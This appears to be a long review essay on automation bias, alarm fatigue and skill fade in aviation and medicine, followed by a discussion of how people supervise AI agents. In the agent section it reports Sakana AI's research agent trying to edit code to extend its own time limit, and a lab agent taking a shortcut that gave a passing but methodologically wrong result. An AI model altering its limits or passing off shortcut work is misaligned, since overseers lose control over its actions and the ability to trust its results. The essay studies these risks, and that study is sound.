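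Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, so the gap in the three with planted errors was probably about twice as large. However, part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the other doctors. To find out how often bad advice spoils a sound judgement, researchers need to know what each person would have decided without advice.

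Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's predictions. In about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong prediction. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. On average, the AI's prediction counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Someone who had first said 40% and then saw a prediction of 60% would typically end up slightly below 50%. Averaging the two estimates is a good policy when the adviser is about as accurate as you are, so some vulnerability to bad advice may be unavoidable if people are to benefit from good advice. The experts did perform better overall with the AI.

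People who agree with an AI's wrong answer may also have got the case wrong without it, so counting agreements can overstate how easily people are misled. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 of the 120, but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also got the case wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a right answer to a wrong one.

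*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. As in the Pakistani trial, the experiment compared bad advice with good advice, not with unaided judgement. The researchers also invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

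Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't, and a classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart. If the doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have looked different. But the trial included no planted errors, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have caught one.

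### When most alarms are false

An alarm spares people from constant watching, but it works only if they respond to it. Suppose one case in 10,000 is faulty, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off by mistake in 1% of sound cases. In a million cases, it would catch 99 of the 100 faults and give 9,999 false alarms.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
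| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, which is about 1%. This surprises people because the alarm is right in about 99% of cases. But there are 9,999 sound cases for every faulty one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, staff will spend about eight and a half hours for each fault they find.

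Making the alarm more sensitive hardly helps. If it caught every fault, 100 of 10,099 alarms would be real, which is still about 1%. Reducing false alarms works much better. If the alarm went off by mistake in only 0.01% of sound cases, there would be about 100 false alarms to 99 real ones. A second check with the same error rates, applied only to cases that set off the first alarm, would achieve nearly the same result, provided the two checks didn't make the same mistakes.

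People who hear many false alarms tend to respond slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. If 99 out of 100 alarms are false, a person who ignores one will usually be right, and each quiet shift appears to justify the habit. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care units and judged about 89% of them false. People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another can develop a similar habit of clicking "yes".

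Designers have a reason to set alarms too sensitively, because a missed fault may lead to an inquiry, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of somebody else's time. They may also overlook how rare the fault is when they choose the setting. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators.

### Which remedies have worked

According to Noyes, Mackworth found that performance on the clock test improved with shorter working periods, breaks, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines. Most employers can use the first three. Rotating people between tasks gives them a break from the screen without leaving them idle, but the airport trial suggests that the length of each turn should depend on how busy they are.

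Misses caused by rarity are hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people detected rare targets more often only when the sessions included bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that they lowered people's thresholds for reporting a target.

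The method also worked with newly trained airport screeners. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test with five sets of images, with banned objects scarce in all but the fourth. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were scarce again. Airports can get a similar benefit by projecting fictional weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. The fictional weapons also let managers measure how many threats each screener catches, which they can't do with real weapons because they never hear about most of those that get through.

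Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail on purpose, because operators would then stop trusting it. An airport can avoid this problem by showing screeners fictional weapons in bags, without making the X-ray machine fail, and telling them straight away that the weapons were fictional.

Hospitals have had some success redesigning alarms. In *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the settings on a cardiac ward so that monitors no longer sounded for minor events and nurses had to deal with the alarms that remained. Audible alarms fell from about 88,000 to about 10,000 a week. The study compared one ward before and after the change, so it is better evidence that the noise was unnecessary than that patients were safer.

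Designers can also change how a machine presents its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, with either no advice or GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. When the AI's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time if they saw a ranked list of five possibilities, about 30% if they saw a step-by-step explanation, and 25% to 31% if they saw a single diagnosis. The step-by-step group was also 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI, although GPT-4 made slightly fewer mistakes in that format. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes, however, that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

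A warning about the particular recommendation may be more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light also depended on other AI models, so it would show green for a wrong recommendation if they all made the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1.

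The most direct remedy for automation bias is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To trust or to think*, tested this and two related methods, which made people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's advice did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The participants were online volunteers choosing food, so the result may not apply to specialists with a full list of patients.

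Forming a judgement before consulting the machine also takes time. Bainbridge cited an older study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. An organisation that asks its staff to form their own judgement every time should not expect the machine to save them much work.

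## Can someone who rarely practises still take over?

Noticing a fault helps little unless someone can deal with it. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process, the knowledge to diagnose the fault, and an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing.

Bainbridge illustrated manual skill with studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators used as few actions as possible, and the process settled smoothly. Inexperienced ones kept overshooting and correcting. She argued that a skilled operator who now only watches an automated plant may become a beginner again, and will then have trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.

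People recall diagnostic knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that people would retain much from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

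Even a highly practised expert walks into the control room without a current picture of the system. An operator builds that picture over time by working out predictions and decisions from the readings, so earlier training can't supply it.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m. UTC. One copilot stayed at the controls, while a more experienced one monitored the instruments and dealt with any failures. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next and published its final report in 2012.

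At 2:10:05, the airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the speed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic control of engine power did too. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The copilot who was flying said, "I have the controls." The plane was rolling to the right, and he moved his stick from side to side almost as far as it would go. He also pulled it back, which raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11.

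Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring copilot said that they had lost the airspeed readings. He read out failure messages from a screen, but none showed what the problem was. When he noticed that the plane was climbing, he told his colleague several times to go down. The flying copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the plane kept climbing and losing speed. By 2:10:36, one of the airspeed displays was correct again.

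At 2:10:51, the stall warning began to sound continuously. Pilots learn in basic training to lower the nose when this happens, but the copilot at the controls applied full power and kept pulling back on the stick. The plane reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The plane was at about 35,000 feet, where it had been when he left, but it was now falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. The measured airspeed then dropped so low that the computers rejected the readings that trigger the stall warning, and the warning stopped. From then on, lowering the nose could set it off again. At least twice, the copilot who was flying responded by pulling back, which silenced it. The plane hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA thought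 that by about 2:12 only an extremely determined crew who understood the situation might still have recovered.

The crew had trouble with every part of the takeover. The BEA described the flying copilot's first movements as "abrupt and excessive" for high altitude, where there is little margin between normal flight and a stall. Neither copilot had ever trained in flying by hand at that height, and airline pilots don't do it in normal service, so they lacked the skill because they had never learned it, not because it had faded.

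Their diagnostic knowledge did not fit the situation either. They had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but in that exercise the speeds disagreed without any failure messages, whereas the real failure produced a stream of them. They had last practised stalls when they learned to fly a smaller Airbus, in one or two simulator sessions. Those stalls were at low altitude, and the pilots knew that the stall warning was coming. On the night of the accident, the copilot who was flying may have believed that the plane was going too fast.

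The monitoring copilot was busy with the messages and didn't notice the climb at first. He could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the stick, and his colleague never said what he was trying to do. The captain had even less information. He would have had to ask the copilots what had happened, and there was no time.

A single accident cannot show how often takeovers fail, and past successes are poor evidence that people are ready for a harder takeover. The BEA also studied earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings while cruising, and found that none of the crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre. Almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. None of the planes strayed far from its flight path, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities concluded that having a procedure had dealt with the risk, even though the crews had come through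 safely without using it.

### What pilots retain

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. It followed up a 1971 study of pilots who trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. The pilots in the 1971 study could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

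The 2014 results were similar, although these pilots flew for a living. Only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automatic aids off, but the group handled the aircraft reasonably well without them. During the descent towards the airport, for example, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases without the aids and 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

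The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They still knew how to operate the older navigation equipment, but most of their serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out their position and decide what to do next.

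Casner and colleagues also turned off the automatic failure alerts and made every airspeed display inaccurate, much as ice had done on the Air France flight. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed the problem. But 15 also let the plane slow down until the stall warning went off. Most of them then lowered the nose, unlike the Air France copilot. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the others set off between 4 and 13.

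Pilots who reported the most mind-wandering when a researcher asked them every couple of minutes during the session also had the most stall warnings (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose the ability to diagnose faults. That is plausible, but the study measured attention and performance on the same day, so it may only have identified pilots who were distracted that day. It also had no earlier test of the same pilots, and 16 volunteers are too few to give precise error rates. The evidence that automation made diagnosis harder than handling is weaker than the evidence that the difference exists.

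In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) reported less reassuring results on handling. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and they performed below the standard required for an airline pilot's certificate. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, and a pilot can fall below an examiner's standard without making one.

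*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) studied a much larger sample of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Each flew a precision approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. Pilots on long-haul fleets did worse than those on short-haul fleets, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots can log many hours with little practice of this kind. The captain of the Air France flight had flown 346 hours in the previous six months but made only 18 landings. The pilots in the study were not randomly assigned to their fleets, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

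### Colonoscopy with the AI turned off

The best-known evidence about AI comes from four Polish clinics, where doctors began using software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The clinics were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the doctors still performed many examinations without it.

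In the three months before the AI software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

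According to The Hospitalist, detection fell at all four clinics, though by very different amounts, so it is less likely that one badly run clinic produced the result. The less common but more serious findings changed little. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found cancer in eight patients afterwards compared with six before, but these numbers are too small to rule out harm.

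The study compares two periods, and more than the software may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, objected that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas whether or not they have used AI. A comparison group of clinics that never adopted the software would have helped settle this, but the study had none.

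Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost any skill. They still did nearly half of the examinations in the second period unaided, and three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when they had AI assistance. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark something might search less thoroughly on a day when it is off. This would be just as bad for the patient, but a reminder at the start of the day might correct it more easily than retraining.

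van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another of the letters, call the change "skill reallocation". They distinguish this gradual change from automation bias. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may put more effort into others, such as inspecting hidden areas of the bowel. The writers consider this harmful only if the clinic fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. However, the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had got better at anything else.

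Budzyń and his colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real. They also pointed out that existing trials of the software would overstate its benefit if the doctors in them got worse at working without AI because they used it on other days. They cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If every comparison group had declined as much as the Polish doctors did, the real gain would be about 2 points.

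### Learning with AI from the start

The pilots and doctors in these studies had learned their work before they handed part of it to a machine, but newcomers may never learn it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the library less well afterwards on average, though those who kept thinking about the problem while using it learned more than those who left the coding to it.

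Gan and Gan (2026) caution in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that this experiment is about forming a skill and does not measure how an existing one deteriorates over the years. For an employer, though, failing to form skills and losing them both lead to a shortage of people who can take over. Experienced staff eventually leave, and Anthropic, for example, has cut its entry-level hiring as agents have taken on more of the work.

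### Why a better checker can weaken the reserve

The economist Li Gan and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, study an organisation that checks its work with both people and an automated checker. They focus on its verification capacity, meaning people's ability to detect a specified error without the usual automated check. In their model, the organisation knows that skills fade, suffers the full harm of every missed error, and chooses how much practice and training to pay for to keep its total costs down. The model does not assume that managers are careless or short-sighted.

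The model uses d′, the measure of how well someone can tell a fault from a normal case. When sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add up:

d′² = basic evidence + human capability + automated checker

Basic evidence, which people without specialist training could see, counts for 0.25. When the checker fails, its term drops to zero. If the false alarm rate stays at 5%, the share of errors detected depends only on the total.

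Each addition to the total helps less when the total is high. Suppose training raises staff capability from 1 to 2. With the weakest of the three checkers in Gan and Gan's illustration, worth 2.25, this raises detection by about 9 percentage points. With the strongest, worth 16, it raises detection by only about 0.2 points, because the checker already catches nearly everything. With no checker, the same training would raise detection by about 14 points. But the organisation gets that benefit only during an interruption, and in the illustration a working checker has only a 3% chance of being interrupted in the next period. So an organisation with an excellent checker has little reason to pay for training.

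Gan and Gan calculated what three such organisations would do after the checker had worked for a long time, and how they would cope when it failed.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
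| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. The table shows a failure at the worst moment, after a long spell without trouble, when staff detect 21.5% of errors, not far above the 12.6% that people without specialist training would manage. They start rebuilding their skills at once and nearly catch up after ten periods, but many errors get through in the meantime. Averaged over all the simulated interruptions, staff would detect about 28% of errors in the first period.

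Using the strongest checker makes sense by the organisation's own standards. With the checker out of action a fifth of the time, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors over the long run if it uses the strongest checker and 15.0% if it uses the weakest. The strongest checker leaves it worse off during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% of errors instead of 23.0%, but it catches enough extra errors the rest of the time to more than make up for this. The policy becomes dangerous if errors are more common or more harmful during an interruption. A faulty software update, for example, might disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time.

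Gan and Gan prove part of this mathematically in a two-period version of the model, where the organisation decides today how much to spend on being ready tomorrow. A better checker never leads it to invest more in human capability, and leads it to invest less if it was investing anything. The proof requires that extra skill prevent fewer errors as the working checker improves, which is true in the model whenever the checker detects at least half of the errors using only the basic evidence. Some real tools could break this condition by giving experts more to interpret, which would make their skill more valuable.

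The percentages in the table, including the drop from 99.3% to 21.5%, are illustrative and do not forecast results for any real organisation. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate at which skill fades and the frequency of interruptions, and did not estimate them from any workplace. They acknowledge that the aviation and colonoscopy studies do not isolate the mechanism they describe. To test it, they propose giving a checking tool to different teams at randomly chosen times and periodically testing everyone without the tool.

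### When new training arrives too late

Retraining staff after the checker fails can't help with the first decisions, as Gan and Gan show with a simple calculation. In their example, people need a capability of 1 to detect enough errors, and they lose 10% of their remaining capability each period. New training first makes a difference four periods after the checker fails, so existing staff have to cover the present decision and the next three.

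If they start with exactly 1, they meet the requirement only once. Their capability then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, they have to start with:

1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

From there, capability falls to about 1.235, then 1.111, then 1. The extra 37% only offsets the decline before training takes effect, so the starting requirement depends heavily on how long that takes. If it took eight periods, the requirement would rise to about 2.09.

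The calculation assumes that the interruption lasts through all four decisions, that no training already under way will finish in time, and that doing the work by hand during the interruption does not restore anyone's skill. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a smaller reserve may be enough. For example, a plant with trainees due to qualify next month needs a smaller reserve than one with no trainees. The result does not depend on why skill is fading, but to use it, an organisation has to measure how fast its own staff lose skill and how long training takes.

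### Ways to keep people ready

Simulators let people practise handling failures that would be too dangerous or too rare to practise on the real system. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people could learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. If a fault appears as changes over time, the simulator has to reproduce those changes. In medicine, Gan and Gan cite a review in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did.

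A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions didn't cover a problem. The BEA similarly complained that airline pilots more or less knew which failures to expect in training, and so never experienced the shock of a real one there. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better in the test than those who didn't, possibly because airlines repeat the same few failures. Varying the faults and not announcing them in advance would be sensible, though none of these studies tested whether it helps.

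Periods of manual work maintain routine skill more directly. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. At Yokkaichi, an hour of this would give operators about four valve adjustments to make. It would also update their understanding of how the column is behaving, which no simulator can do. But an ordinary hour is unlikely to include a serious fault, so manual work gives less practice in diagnosis.

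Manual work can also disadvantage the people the system serves. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI turned off, in routine work or in simulation. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, some patients examined during routine work without it will go home with a growth that the software would have marked. A clinic can avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, or by having a colleague watch the AI's output and speak up only if the doctor misses something.

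Encouraging people to practise may not be enough. In 2013 the American aviation regulator advised airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots actually flew by hand. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade press article, reports that some pilots leave the autopilot on because they fear that an imperfect manual approach will trigger an alert in the airline's flight-data monitoring, so an airline that wants its pilots to practise has to tolerate some imperfect approaches.

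Legal minimums make the practice compulsory. Gan and Gan compare two American rules:

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter | Three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days |
| If they fall short | 40 hours of supervised work before returning | They may not serve until they have regained the experience |

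Operators must also pass a yearly operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. This seems a better model for supervisors than the take-off and landing rule, because it covers diagnosis as well as routine work and checks whether the practice has been effective. The take-off and landing rule mostly protects handling skills, which the evidence suggests pilots retain fairly well. The monitoring copilot on the Air France flight was properly qualified and had flown the outward journey to Rio to meet a similar requirement for recent experience, but this had not prepared him for a stall at 38,000 feet.

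Hours on shift can also be misleading, since a reactor operator may spend most of them watching equipment that works. Gan and Gan would set the minimum according to how many errors people need to catch, and test them by planting cases with known errors among sound ones. Such tests have to be large, because one with 100 cases of each kind could distinguish staff who catch half of the errors from staff who catch 90%, but would probably miss a loss of skill from one period to the next.

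An organisation can also reduce how much it asks of people during an interruption. If staff in the strongest-checker example accepted false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, they would detect 50.6% of errors when the checker first failed, up from 21.5%, with no extra training, but they would have four times as many false alarms to investigate. A software company can often avoid this extra work by holding back changes until the checker is working again.

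An aircraft cannot be stopped in flight, but its crew may be able to keep it stable with a simple, heavily practised response while they work out what is wrong. Bainbridge thought that even this was too slow for failures that unfold within a few seconds, and that the response to those had to be automatic, however much it cost. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

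## How much human attention do AI agents need?

Unlike an aircraft in flight, an AI agent can usually stop and wait for a person, so its supervisor is less likely to have to react correctly within seconds. Supervising agents is difficult because of the amount of work they do. One person can start ten agents in a few minutes, and each may open files, run programs and edit documents for most of an hour before reporting back. The person then has to decide how much of this work to check, and when.

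In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh studied this problem in a computational biology laboratory. The scientists there were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks using methods that other scientists would accept.

### One task from goal to result

One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light that turned on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame, and the scientists asked an agent to compare the flies' speeds with the light on and with it off.

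An agent combines a language model, which turns a goal into a plan, with software that carries out the plan by running programs and using files. The scientists expected a short plan. The agent should have calculated each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then averaged those figures across all the flies.

The agent produced a tidy results file with numbers close enough to the right answer to pass. But when the team checked its steps, they found that it had used one fly, which had plenty of labelled data, to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

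Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the room for error between a person's request and an agent's actions. A person can try to narrow this gap before the agent starts, while it works or after it finishes.

Before the agent starts, a person can set limits, such as which folders it may open, how much computing time it may use and which actions need approval. They can also give guidance, such as telling it to average each fly's data separately. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much to specify, because a very detailed prompt might do the scientifically interesting part of the task for the agent and spoil the test. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run. Outside a test, it is fine to help the agent, but a person who has to write out every step of the method saves much less time.

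Limits also need to be set where the agent can't change them. In 2024, Sakana AI tested an agent meant to automate scientific research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster.

Watching an agent work is demanding because its log can scroll past faster than anyone can interpret it. A well-chosen check can make this easier. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two waves that rise and fall in turn. If it doesn't, a scientist can see at a glance that something has gone wrong. The plot can't reveal every error, though. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between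 them can shift every label by one frame while the plot still looks plausible.

Auditing an agent's work afterwards can reveal errors that don't show in the result, as it did with the flies, but it takes time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents, was asked which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Asking an agent to explain what it did is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

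According to Passi and Singh, people can supervise an agent effectively only if they know what it can and can't do, can observe its actions, can control its behaviour, and have a chance to intervene in time. They argue that timely intervention depends on the other three conditions, but that builders concentrate on it because a confirmation button is easier to design than a usable account of the agent's work. In the fly task, someone who saw only the results file might have had no reason to intervene, whatever controls they had.

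### How developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work, most of them daily. The developers set restrictions before giving an agent a task, worked on the plan with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. Much of their supervision therefore happened before the agent did anything, whereas earlier research had mostly looked at people checking finished output.

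The developers also took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, even though a test can miss a bad method, as the laboratory's test did. Drawing on the same interviews, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect supervision. That seems reasonable for a small change that is easy to undo, but less so for one that deletes a customer database.

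Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, but not of how common they are or how many errors they catch. Passi co-wrote all three of these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups would be.

Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, cover far more people. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed about 750 sessions did it in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and sometimes intervening.

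Part of the rise in interruptions is expected, because people who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, while people who have turned approvals off have to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those who found the agent useful from the start, so the comparison doesn't show how any one person changed. The number of interruptions also doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

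Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of the company's February 2026 study. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic inferred that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang". The Decoder notes that Anthropic supported this with an estimate that one of its models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. At that rate, someone still has to check the results to find the half that failed.

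### How much time it takes

Anthropic's study of its own staff, by Wilmers and colleagues, used records of what people did, surveys and interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research departments. These figures leave out agents that ran entirely on their own, so they understate total machine work. But an hour of agent work is not equivalent to an hour of human work, and the ratio doesn't measure how much supervision the agents needed.

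The study also estimated how long one employee would take to read everything their agents produced in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a post on a blog about software and its failures, compares the results with a 40-hour week:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
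| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The researchers took the average output per session in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. They counted each token as three-quarters of a word and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, an engineer would need 424 hours, or about two and a half weeks without sleep, to read one week's output of about 6.4 million words.

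Reading at 250 words a minute is realistic for ordinary prose, but checking code for mistakes is much slower. On the other hand, agents produce a lot of intermediate text that nobody needs to read. The estimates therefore show that engineers can't read everything agents write, but they don't show how much time good supervision would take.

### When agents wait for people

Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. Hochstein points out that they do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If an engineer kept five sessions open and exactly one was running at any moment, the agents would also be idle 80% of the time. Nothing would be lost if the engineer could not use the extra work. An idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, so an employer might be willing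 to keep several waiting to save a person a few minutes.

To show that the waiting kept people from useful work, researchers would need to free up some people's attention and measure whether they got more done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It describes an automated check that replaces most permission requests. Among business customers, people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes. But these people chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

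People do run out of attention if they supervise enough agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail. Suppose ten agents each work for 15 minutes and then ask a question that takes their supervisor two minutes to answer. Answering all ten takes 20 minutes, so each agent spends five of every 20 minutes waiting for its answer, and the supervisor never gets a break.

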